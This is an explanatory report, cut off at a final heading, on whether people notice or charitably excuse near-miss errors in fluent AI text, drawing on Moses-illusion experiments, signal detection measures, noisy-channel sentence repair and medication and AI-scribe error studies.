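# Do people catch the small, plausible errors of fluent AI, or read past them?

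## What is a near-miss error, and how can scrutiny be told from charity?

A near-miss error is a wrong output that closely resembles the right one in wording, value or logic. Chatbots, coding assistants and other systems built on large language models (programs trained to produce text) make such errors in sentences that read as smoothly as their correct ones. Whoever uses or approves the output has to find the error by reading. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction, medicine and software engineering have studied how well people do this, often using different names for the same behaviour.

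Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the height of Mount Everest, which is 8,849 metres. A slightly wrong reply swaps two digits and gives 8,489 metres, and an absurd one gives 89 metres. If the rest of the sentence stays the same, all three replies are equally fluent, because fluency is how easily a text reads and depends on its language and presentation, not on its truth. The 8,489-metre reply is a near miss, while the 89-metre reply is a crude error, which shows on a quick reading because it conflicts with common knowledge, with itself or with the request.

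Readers might respond to a near miss in either of two ways. They may look harder, because a reader who half remembers the right figure has a specific discrepancy to check, while an absurd answer needs no checking. Or they may miss the error because they see the figure they expect, or notice it and let it go because the answer is nearly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, lean towards the second view. They argue that language models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as facts, which makes the errors difficult to detect. Their position paper builds on earlier work, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but does not measure it.

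### Distance, plausibility and harm

People who call an error small may mean that it is close to the right answer, that it looks plausible, or that it does little damage. An error can have one of these properties without the others. Giving Everest's height as 88,849 metres adds only one digit to the correct figure, but it is absurd to anyone who knows roughly how high airliners fly. Many readers would believe that Kangchenjunga is the world's second-highest mountain, though the name looks nothing like the right answer, K2. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A Himalayan climber would probably notice that 8,489 metres is wrong, while most other people would read on.

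How close an error is to the right answer depends on how distance is measured. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a broken calculator. In their illustration, it returns 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5, where the answer is 25. Each wrong result is one character away from the right one, but in value they are off by 4, 180 and 50. Sun and colleagues point out that people have rough expectations of a tool's results, such as the size of a product or its last digit, and use these to spot obviously wrong outputs. The minus sign makes −25 easy to spot. The 21 is also detectable, since a multiple of five ends in 0 or 5, but only by someone who stops to apply the rule.

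Sun and colleagues use a threshold for harm, calling an error critical once its distance from the right output is large enough to make the task go worse. A household robot that mistakes the tomato it needs for an apple will fail, while a mistake about the bread may not matter. This separates the size of an error from its harm, but it still assumes that harm begins beyond some distance, and in medicine a very short distance can be enough. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and a transcript that has "isn't" for "is". The error reverses the clinical meaning but hardly changes the word error rate, the standard count of wrong, missing and added words. Two clinicians rated 298 pairs of true and machine-made transcripts for how far the error would change their understanding of the patient's condition.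 The usual text measures tracked those ratings poorly, and measures of meaning did only somewhat better than counts of words. Harm is also partly a matter of judgement, as the clinicians agreed on 79% of the pairs and mostly differed over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

A tiny error in a drug dose can be dangerous. Fyhr and Akselsson (2012), in *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, reviewed 60 reported errors with injected or infused cancer drugs in Sweden. In one of them, a nurse prepared 20 mg of vincristine instead of the prescribed 2.0 mg, a difference of only a decimal point on paper. Colleagues noticed the same afternoon, but the patient suffered serious neurological harm, spent time on a respirator and died seven months later. (Fyhr and Akselsson classed the case as harm, not as a death to which the error may have contributed.) In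 two other cases, nurses stopped an infusion because it was the wrong colour (methotrexate should be yellow and doxorubicin red), but a lost decimal point gives no such cue.

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* includes six decimal errors among the error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, five of which led to a tenfold infusion rate. In one, staff programmed a pump for 0.3 mL/h of norepinephrine when the prescription was for 0.03. People made these errors, but an AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into a draft note for the doctor to sign, can make the same ones. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) notes that an error of a single word or character can change a medication name, unit or quantity.

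For these reasons, this report defines a near-miss error by resemblance alone, regardless of the harm it does. Patient-safety specialists use "near miss" differently, for an error that someone caught before it reached the patient. *Medication Management Service for Old Age Homes in Hong Kong* applies the term to ten wrong doses that nursing staff corrected before giving them out. The vincristine overdose was not a near miss under that definition.

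### Four responses to one error

Suppose an AI scribe writes "20 mg" for "2.0 mg" and a doctor signs the note. The doctor may have overlooked the error, failing to register it at all. The doctor may instead have repaired it, reading the text as the intended 2.0 mg, with or without noticing the slip. Or the doctor may have excused it, noticing the error but treating it as minor or understandable, perhaps expecting the pharmacist to correct it. Repairing and excusing are the two forms of charitable reinterpretation, or charity for short. Overlooking is not charity, because the reader isn't giving the text the benefit of the doubt.

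Scrutiny is extra checking prompted by suspicion. It shows in the time a person spends, the sources they open, the tests they run or the objections they make. It doesn't always find the error. A doctor can reopen the recording, listen to the wrong passage and sign the note anyway.

A study has to record more than the signature to tell the four responses apart. The table lists the evidence each would ordinarily leave.

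| Response | Error report, if someone asks | Later recall | Checking | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking | None | The wrong content, as fact | No more than for a correct text | Unchanged |
| Repair | None, or a mention of the slip | The right content | Little or none extra | Unchanged, or slightly lower |
| Excusing | The slip, with a low rating for seriousness | The wrong content, known to be wrong | Little or none extra | Little changed |
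| Scrutiny | A doubt or an objection | Depends on what the checking turned up | More time, sources or tests | Falls if the checking confirms the error |

No single measure is enough. Recall tests help distinguish readers who overlooked an error from those who corrected it without noticing, but a doctor who already knew the usual dose might give it from memory without having read the line properly, so the researcher also needs to know what participants knew at the start. People who expect to be asked about errors read more like proofreaders. Trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review experiments on AI advice and distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour: people may distrust a system and still have to use it.

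Evidence is usually thinner outside the laboratory. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent in about their AI-written notes. Of 50,123 consultations, only 467 (under 1%) drew a written comment, and 415 of the 470 doctors never sent one. Doctors who sent no comment may still have noticed errors. They can correct a note without telling anyone, as Dai and colleagues point out, and a doctor who excused a slip or mentally corrected it would have sent no comment either. A log of edits would identify the corrected notes, but it would not distinguish doctors who overlooked an error from those who noticed it but left the note unchanged.

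### What an acceptance rate hides

Three established terms describe how people go wrong with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to let such advice replace one's own checking, either by following it or by missing what it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of both forms from aviation and monitoring tasks that predate current AI. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative.

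Researchers often measure reliance by the share of AI suggestions that people accept, but very different reviewers can have the same acceptance rate. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and two reviewers each accept 90. The first accepts all the right answers and rejects the ten wrong ones. The second accepts all ten wrong answers and rejects ten right ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that no acceptance rate has become the agreed norm and lists several tests for an excessive one. One test is whether the rate is higher than the system's accuracy, and both reviewers pass it. Another is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The second reviewer fails this test, having accepted 100% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones. A stricter test also considers what people would have decided without the AI. It compares how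 often people who would have been right accepted a wrong suggestion with how often people who would have been wrong accepted a right one.

Any study of overreliance has to separate acceptance of correct answers from acceptance of wrong ones, but this still doesn't show why someone accepted a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The extra effort doesn't make an error harder to see, so some participants may have noticed it and let it stand, which is excusing or something close to it. Others may have looked less carefully because finding an error would have meant more work, which would also lower the correction rate.

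### Sensitivity and suspicion

Someone who flags many near misses may be good at spotting them, or may simply flag a lot. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction for advice, separating how often a person follows the AI from how well that person tells the available signals apart. Signal detection theory is the older and more common tool for making this distinction. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people watching for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

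The theory supposes that every answer gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, which can be thought of as a feeling that something is off. Wrong answers produce more of it on average, but the amount varies, so some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags an answer when the evidence passes a threshold. Flagging a wrong answer is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Two quantities follow from the two rates, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

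d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong answers and the average from correct ones. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for calling something wrong, relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag answers. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. They cannot be applied directly if someone flags everything or nothing, because 0% and 100% have no finite z, so researchers must adjust the rates slightly or use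 a better test.

In an invented example, reviewers read a mixture of correct answers, near misses and crude errors, and flag 10% of the correct answers, 30% of the near misses and 80% of the crude errors. For crude errors, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. For near misses, it is −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76. With the same threshold, the same reviewers are much worse at telling near misses from correct answers than they are at telling crude errors from correct answers.

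Now the reviewers see a warning that the AI makes subtle mistakes. They flag 45% of the near misses, up from 30%, and 20% of the correct answers.

| Comparison with correct answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude errors, no warning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Near misses, no warning | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Near misses, after the warning | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

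With the warning, sensitivity falls very slightly, while the criterion drops from 0.90 to 0.48 because the reviewers have become more suspicious of every answer. (The two rows without a warning have the same threshold. Their values of c differ only because c is measured from a midpoint, which lies elsewhere for crude errors.) In a batch of 1,000 answers with 100 near misses and 900 correct answers, the reviewers would catch 45 errors instead of 30 and raise 180 false alarms instead of 90. Only a fifth of their flags would point to a real error, down from a quarter. That may still be worthwhile if a missed error can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to check, but the reviewers are no better at telling near misses from correct answers. If the warning had raised the near-miss figure to 45% and left false alarms at 10%, d′ would have risen to about 1.16. A plain percentage of correct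 decisions would not show this difference, since with equal numbers of near misses and correct answers it rises from 60% to 62.5% in the example even though d′ falls slightly. Experiments would have to show whether real warnings behave like the invented one.

The standard can shift far more than this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to review possible errors in notes from three commercial AI scribes. When instructed to refute a suspected error wherever that was defensible, the model upheld 9.3% of 1,295 candidates. With a lenient instruction and the same evidence and settings, the same model upheld 79.0%. The reviewers were machines and the audit reports no d′, so the result does not establish what happened to sensitivity. It does show that a count of flagged errors means little unless the standard is known. A physician on the team examined nine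 important candidates that the strict review had rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine failures. The recorded grounds for rejecting them included documentation convention and immateriality, which is much closer to excusing an error than to overlooking it.

The same difficulty affects d′ when the reviewers are people, because d′ is calculated from what they flag, not what they notice. Suppose one group notices 30 of 100 near misses and flags them all, while another notices 60, excuses half as trivial and flags the other 30. If both groups flag 10% of the correct answers, both have a d′ of 0.76, although the second group would reach about 1.53 if it flagged everything it saw. Signal detection can separate an ability to find errors from a general readiness to object, but it cannot by itself separate failing to notice near misses from charity, which is noticing them and letting them pass.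 Telling those two apart requires asking the reviewers afterwards whether they saw anything wrong, however minor, in the answers they let through.

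## Why do people overlook a wrong word that resembles the right one?

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark in the Bible was Noah's. Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. The name Moses is a near-miss error, placed in a question instead of an answer. Researchers can check separately whether each participant knows that Noah built the ark, so they can identify people who knew enough to find the mistake but still overlooked it.

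Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson's participants missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time across four questions, even though they had been warned that some questions might have no correct answer. When the questions were rephrased as statements to judge true or false ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), participants still missed 26.5% of the errors.

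### How close the wrong name has to be

Erickson and Mattson also varied the name, using Abraham, Adam and Nixon as well as Moses. The illusion disappeared with Nixon. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of such experiments and gives the results of this one for each group of names. People missed 35.8% of the original wrong names, 33.2% of other names close in meaning, and 13.5% of names chosen for their similar sound. The last average comes almost entirely from one of the four sound-alikes, which people missed 53% of the time. They missed the other three 0%, 0% and 1% of the time.

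Later experiments found the same pattern. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), people missed 29% of wrong names that were closely related to the right one and 16% of less related ones. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) first had participants learn word pairs that linked the wrong name to a concept from the sentence in which it would later appear. This raised the share of misses from 30% to 44% for closely related names and from 17% to 32% for less related ones. After this training, people missed less related names about as often as they missed closely related names without it. The pairs made the wrong name seem to belong in the story without teaching people anything false about it.

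Similar sound can also hide an error. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people about the famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. According to Büttner's table, people caught a wrong name 91% of the time when it was unrelated to the right one, 77% when it sounded similar, 67% when it was related in meaning, and 51% when it was similar in both ways. Büttner objects that Louis and Neil Armstrong share more than a sound, since "Armstrong" alone is the correct surname.

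The error need not involve a name. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a plane crash should be buried. When one version of the question referred to the "surviving dead", only 23% of people noticed the error. "Dead" fits a question about burial so well that few readers stopped at the word before it. When the accident was a bicycle crash, which seldom brings mass burials to mind, between 73% and 93% noticed that survivors do not need burying, compared with 26% to 46% for a plane crash. Even a crude error, such as a phrase that contradicts itself, can go unnoticed as easily as a wrong word that resembles the right one if the rest of the scene supports it.

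### Four explanations

Reder and Kusbit (1991) considered four possible reasons why people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Readers might notice the wrong name but cooperate by answering the intended question. They might read carelessly and never take in the name. They might take it in but fail to retrieve the fact about Noah. Or they might compare the question with memory only approximately and accept a close enough match, which Reder and Kusbit called partial matching. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the evidence that led the group to reject the other three explanations.

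The cooperation explanation matters most here because, if it is right, people notice the wrong word and politely ignore it rather than overlook it. Reder and Kusbit tested this with two sets of instructions. They told one group to ignore small slips and answer the gist of each question, so that "two" was correct. They told the other group to take each question literally and say "can't say" if it contained an error. If people normally notice the slip, the literal task should be easier, because the gist task adds the step of ignoring it. But people were faster and made fewer errors with the gist instructions. In the first experiment, by Büttner's figures, they got about 76% right when answering for gist. Under the literal instructions they got 62% right when few terms in the question were associated with the answer, and only 42% when many were.

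Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this comparison assumes people remember and follow the instructions, and that the gist task may be easier only because it matches the low-effort way they read anyway. The misses themselves are harder to dismiss as politeness. People in the literal group answered about a third of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, although the experimenters had asked them to report errors and given them a phrase for doing so. Politeness also gives people little reason to call a false statement true in the true-or-false experiments.

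If people miss a wrong name because they read carelessly, they should spend less time on it when they miss it. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long readers spent on each word. If anything, readers spent longer on the wrong names they missed than on those they caught. To test whether people miss the error because they fail to recall the correct fact, Reder and Kusbit had people study the relevant facts beforehand, including that Noah took the animals. This made answers faster and more accurate but did not reliably improve detection. Across two of the experiments, people missed 31% of the distortions after studying the facts and 35% without studying them.

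Kamas and colleagues explain partial matching with a network model of memory. Each word in a question activates the concepts connected to it, and some of that activation reaches the stored story of the ark. If enough reaches it, the reader accepts the story as the right match and reports the answer it contains. "Animals", "two of each kind" and "ark" all contribute. "Moses" does too, because Moses and Noah are both bearded biblical figures with a story about water. "Nixon" has no such connections and uses up part of a limited supply of activation, so the story is less likely to receive enough.

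Such a loose process is useful because people have to recognise a face in a new light or a voice on a bad telephone line, and a question seldom repeats a stored fact word for word. Kamas and colleagues cite the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria's patient S., who remembered almost everything exactly as he first encountered it and had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing.

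Partial matching does not explain what readers do with the wrong word. They might overlook "Moses", or they might read it as "Noah" without noticing the error, a repair that noisy-channel theories treat as a sensible guess at what the writer meant. An unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe helps to distinguish these possibilities. Participants saw each question with the wrong name, the right name or no name, and later answered a direct question, such as who took the animals on the ark. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, 2.7% if they had seen the right one and 3.3% if they had seen neither. For the questions that fooled the most people, the figures were 21.5%, 5.0% and 4.6%. Anyone who had silently changed Moses to Noah would have had Noah freshly in mind, so at least some of those who gave the wrong name had probably overlooked the error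 and taken in part of it. The test came only minutes later, and most people did not repeat the wrong name, so it does not show how many of the other misses were repairs.

### Drawing attention to the word

If readers check some words closely and others loosely, emphasising the wrong word should help them notice it. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. Brédart and Modolo (1988) used French sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind". People missed 9.2% of wrong names when the sentence emphasised them, against 34.1% when it emphasised something else. But these experiments had no matching sentences with the right name emphasised, so it is unclear whether readers had become better at spotting errors or only readier to object.

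Kamas and colleagues added the missing comparison with sound questions and applied signal detection analysis. They first had people study the facts, printing "NOAH" in capitals in some sentences and the answer, "TWO", in others. People missed 33% of the distorted questions when the answer had been in capitals and 24% when the name had been. But with the name in capitals they also wrongly rejected slightly more sound questions, and their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart did not differ reliably. Next, the researchers asked one group only to label each question distorted or normal, without answering it. This group labeled 38% of the distorted questions normal. A group that also had to answer gave the expected answer to 37% of the distorted questions and said "don't know" to many of the others.

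Two further experiments printed the critical word in capitals in the question itself. The last experiment asked another question just before the distorted one. This earlier question pointed to something the two figures have in common ("What religions study the story of Moses?"), pointed to a difference ("What sea did Moses part?") or was unrelated. The table shows how often people correctly rejected distorted questions and wrongly rejected undistorted ones. The d′ values are calculated from these group averages.

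| Experiment | Condition | Distorted questions rejected | Sound questions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering and checking | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Task | Checking only | 62% | 11% | 1.53 |
| Capitals, first run | No capitals | 48% | 4% | 1.70 |
| Capitals, first run | Critical word in capitals | 62% | 9% | 1.65 |
| Capitals, second run | No capitals | 53% | 4% | 1.83 |
| Capitals, second run | Critical word in capitals | 66% | 6% | 1.97 |
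| Preceding question | Unrelated | 47% | 4% | 1.68 |
| Preceding question | Shared feature | 48% | 4% | 1.70 |
| Preceding question | Distinguishing feature | 59% | 3% | 2.11 |

Putting a word such as "MOSES" in capitals helped people reject many more of the distorted questions, but much of the gain came from greater suspicion. Kamas and colleagues calculated each participant's sensitivity as A′, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Capitals raised it slightly but reliably, from 0.79 to 0.83 in the first run and from 0.83 to 0.86 in the second, and also shifted people's criterion for calling a question distorted. Even with capitals, people missed about a quarter of the distortions. Only the distinguishing question raised sensitivity without a reliable change in the criterion.

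The paper's subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity", therefore overstates the case. It fits only the two experiments in which sensitivity did not reliably change, and their analyses included just 27 and 52 participants, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The other three experiments found a gain in sensitivity. Kamas and colleagues argue that printing Moses's name in capitals makes everything about him more prominent, including what he shares with Noah, while a question about parting the sea draws attention to a feature that does not fit the ark. If they are right, reminding readers how two similar things differ helps more than telling them to look hard at the word.

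### Paying people to be careful

Participants in a psychology experiment may not care whether they are right. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in four multiple-choice experiments with 914 people. Each question offered the tempting answer, a plainly wrong one, "can't say" for questions with an error in them, and "don't know" as a way to skip. Because the right response was always on the screen, it was hard to believe that the questioner wanted people to ignore the error. In the first experiment, students still chose the tempting answer for an average of 9.74 of the 20 questions with an error.

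The second experiment replaced the answer "can't say" with the clearer "This question can't be answered in this form" and ended by testing whether people knew the correct names. People fell for about 54% of the distorted questions overall and 52% of those where they later showed they knew the fact, so ignorance explained very little of the effect.

The last two experiments added cash incentives. One group gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score on all 40 questions paid €12 on top of a flat fee of €4. For a second group the stakes were 15 cents a question, and a third received only the flat fee. The combined averages for the 20 distorted questions were as follows.

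| Payment per question | Tempting answer | Error correctly reported | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

The fall in tempting answers was statistically reliable in the combined data, but not in the second experiment alone. The rise in correctly reported errors was not reliable. People who stood to lose money skipped more questions, which cost them nothing, but this reflects caution rather than better detection. Larger sums might have more effect, and some people avoid options like "none of the above". Still, the students had a real reason to read carefully and fell for well over a third of the distorted questions.

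Instructions may work better than money. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) told some participants to put accuracy first and others to balance accuracy against speed. The first group missed 18.3% of the errors and the second missed 32.9%, according to Büttner's figures. Büttner gives no false-alarm rate for that experiment, so some or all of the improvement could come from participants being more willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

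### Hard-to-read fonts and typing errors

Fluency itself may make readers less careful. Text that is easy to read tends to feel familiar, and familiar claims seem true and in no need of checking. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, therefore predicted that a hard-to-read font would weaken the Moses illusion. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either plain black Arial or a grey script font. With Arial, 15 of 17 students (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) with the script font. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, using his name in place of Jonah's. The harder font cut the share who answered "whale" or "fish" from 47% to 23%.

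The difficult font also made students less accurate on a question with no wrong word in it. Each student had to say which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% answered correctly with the easy font and 53% with the hard one. None of those who got it wrong said "can't say", so they hadn't mistaken it for a trick question. They named other countries or said that they didn't know. The font seems to have made them distrust the first answer that came to mind, whether or not it was right. The second experiment showed a smaller drop, from 63% to 50%, which could easily be chance.

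Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, analysed answers from 51 people online and found that 92% fell for the Moses question in the easy font and 69% in the hard one. The hard font did not reduce accuracy on the question about Switzerland. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the normal font 69% answered "two", against 66% in the hard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the other researchers, Meyer and colleagues did not warn people that a question might contain an error, so a hard font might help only readers who already expect a trick. Or the small experiments may have exaggerated a weak effect or found one where none exists.

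Studies of other trick questions support the sceptics. Meyer and colleagues combined 17 experiments on three arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in a normal font and 1.42 in a difficult one. In the four experiments that recorded times, people took about 53 seconds with the difficult font and 50 with the normal one, but did no better. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, extended the test to verbal puzzles. The font made no difference in an experiment with 310 people. In a second experiment with 311, a simple instruction to pay attention and reflect substantially raised the success rate. Readers could evidently do better, but the difficult font did not help them do so.

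In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies in which a sentence could contain a typo or a missing word as well as an error like Moses for Noah. The additional mistake seemed to distract readers from the error of meaning. Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing a surface mistake made people read more deeply, and they suggest that shallow reading may be the default.

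### From trivia questions to AI text

Partial matching explains more specifically than fluent wording why a language model's errors might be hard to detect. A model trained to predict text produces words that suit the surrounding words, so its wrong words will often belong to the same subject, as Moses belongs to the Bible. Readers in these experiments missed that kind of word. They also did worse when they had more relevant context. In another of Barton and Sanford's tests, detection of the "survivors" error fell from 76% to 49% when the scenario already included what readers needed to answer the question. A chatbot's reply usually includes plenty of such context.

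The evidence on fonts and typos gives less support to the idea that polish itself makes readers miss errors. AI text rarely contains typos, but if Hsu and Kaiser are right, adding some would draw readers' attention away from a wrong fact. However, neither they nor Song and Schwarz varied how well a passage was written, so clear sentence structure and confident phrasing might affect readers in ways that a script font does not.

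The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to chatbots. In most of the experiments, the wrong word was in a single question, often in background that the reader had no reason to examine, whereas a chatbot's error is often in what the user asked about. The results on emphasis suggest that people are more likely to object to a wrong word there. Kamas and colleagues, like Speckmann and Unkelbach, made half of their questions defective. Errors in a good AI system's output are much rarer, so readers have less reason to be suspicious. But chatbot users can look things up, which the participants could not do or were asked not to do.

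None of these researchers tested a swapped digit or a lost decimal point. Partial matching depends on shared meaning, and 8,489 has few associations with Everest, which is 8,849 metres high. A reader who misses that error may see the digits they expect, or may never have known the exact height.

The largest difference between these experiments and reading AI answers is in what readers know. Researchers chose facts that nearly everyone learns at school and, in the stricter experiments, discarded answers from anyone who turned out not to know them. People usually ask an AI system about things they don't know, so they have no stored fact that contradicts the wrong word, and reading the sentence more closely won't give them one.

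## When do readers mend an error in their heads, and does AI authorship matter?

Many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" understand that the daughter received a candle. The sentence literally means that the candle received the daughter, but it's much more likely that the writer left out "to". Readers who take it that way have repaired the error. In the Moses experiments, partial matching left it unclear whether people had overlooked the wrong name or repaired it. Repair is easier to identify with sentences like the candle one, because researchers can ask people what they took the sentence to mean.

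Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, explain such repairs with a noisy-channel model, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A writer intends one sentence, and noise may change it before it reaches the reader. "Noise" includes typing slips, misreading, mishearing and bad telephone lines. The reader has only the changed words and must work back to what the writer meant:

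P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

The left-hand side is the probability that the writer meant a particular sentence, given the words on the page. It is proportional to P(intended), how likely a writer is to mean that sentence in the first place, multiplied by P(perceived | intended), how likely noise is to turn it into the words on the page. Readers don't have to calculate this consciously. The theory is only that their interpretations match what the formula predicts.

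### One missing word or two

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a writer is 1,000 times as likely to mean that a mother gave a candle to her daughter as that she gave her daughter to a candle. Suppose also that writers leave out a small word like "to" once in 500 times, and that anyone who meant the strange version would almost certainly write it as printed. The odds that "to" is missing are then 1,000 × 1/500, or 2 to 1. This is a probability of about 67%, so the reader should usually repair the sentence.

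By contrast, "The ball kicked the girl" is missing two words, "was" and "by", if the writer meant "The ball was kicked by the girl". The chance of two independent omissions is 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. Even if the sensible meaning is again 1,000 times as likely as the absurd one, the odds of a repair are only 0.004 to 1, or about 0.4%, so the reader should take the sentence literally.

Gibson and colleagues tested four predictions of the model. People should repair a sentence more often if it needs fewer changes. They should repair a missing word more readily than an extra one, because a writer can leave out only the words that are there but could add any word in the language, so any particular addition is less likely. Repairs should become more common when the surrounding text contains more slips, because a slip is then a more likely explanation for an odd sentence. They should become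 rarer when the surrounding text contains more absurd statements, because the writer may then mean an absurd sentence literally.

Participants recruited online read sentences and answered a question about each, such as whether the daughter received something. "Yes" meant that they had repaired the sentence and "no" that they had taken it literally. In the basic version, each person read 10 implausible sentences among 70 plausible ones. To add noise, the researchers introduced errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences by adding, removing or swapping small words. To add absurdity, they made 50 of 160 sentences implausible.

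The table shows the invented example next to results from Gibson's lecture slides, *Language processing over a noisy channel*. The invented figures are based on three assumptions: stray words are as common as missing ones, but only one stray word in ten is "to"; writers of noisy text drop a word once in 100 times; and when the surrounding sentences are absurd, the sensible meaning is only 100 times as likely as the strange one.

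| Change | Probability of repair, invented example | Literal answers in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Two edits instead of one | 67% → 0.4% | 56.1% → 93.4% |
| An extra word instead of a missing one | 67% → 17% | 46.0% → 66.1% |
| More slips in the surrounding text | 67% → 91% | 56.1% → 42.7% |
| More absurd sentences around it | 67% → 17% | 56.1% → 72.6% |

All four predictions held. But in the basic version, people took sentences literally more than half the time instead of repairing them, even when a single change would have made sense of them.

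The result for absurd sentences had two weaknesses. The version with more of them was twice as long, so participants had more time to change their habits, and different people took part in each version. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both and still found that people who saw more implausible sentences read them more literally.

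Most text also comes with context, which the 2013 experiments left out. In *The Effect of Context on Noisy-Channel Sentence Comprehension*, Chen, Nathaniel and colleagues put two sentences before each test sentence. Before "The girl tossed the apple the boy", some participants read that the two children had gone apple picking and that the girl had picked an apple the boy wanted. Others read two unrelated sentences. The relevant context made people more likely to infer that the boy got the apple. It had no such effect on sentences like the one about the ball, which people seldom repair. Everything stayed on the screen while participants answered, so they could reread the sentence.

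These experiments don't show whether people noticed the errors they repaired. Roger Levy, a linguist who also studies noisy language, told MIT News in *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* that people mostly correct errors without noticing. Some participants may also have understood the literal meaning and gone wrong only when they answered the question. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* says the source of these non-literal answers is still controversial.

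### Errors with no correct version behind them

The noisy-channel model assumes that the message was right before something damaged it. This is true of most typing slips and can be true of an AI scribe's errors. If a doctor said "2.0 mg" and the draft note has "20 mg", a reader who infers the smaller dose has recovered what the doctor said. But the repair is only in that reader's head, and unless someone corrects the note, the next reader may take the figure literally.

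A chatbot's false statement may have no correct intention behind it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1988, instead of 1989, as the year the Berlin Wall fell. A historian who typed 1988 by accident would have had the right year in mind, but a language model may have produced it because its training made that the most likely next word. Readers who know the right year can still supply it from their own memory. If they assume that the chatbot "meant" 1989, they credit it with knowledge it may not have.

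To readers who don't know the year, 1988 and 1989 may look equally likely, so the odds start at 1 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. If one written year in 500 contains a typing slip, the odds that 1988 is a slip for 1989 are at most 1 to 500, and it makes sense for them to take the date as written. People repair the candle sentence because its literal meaning is absurd and a sensible sentence is only one word away. The false date is also close to the right one, but it isn't absurd, so nothing prompts a repair. This kind of charity is therefore least able to correct near-miss errors of fact.

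### Expectations about the source

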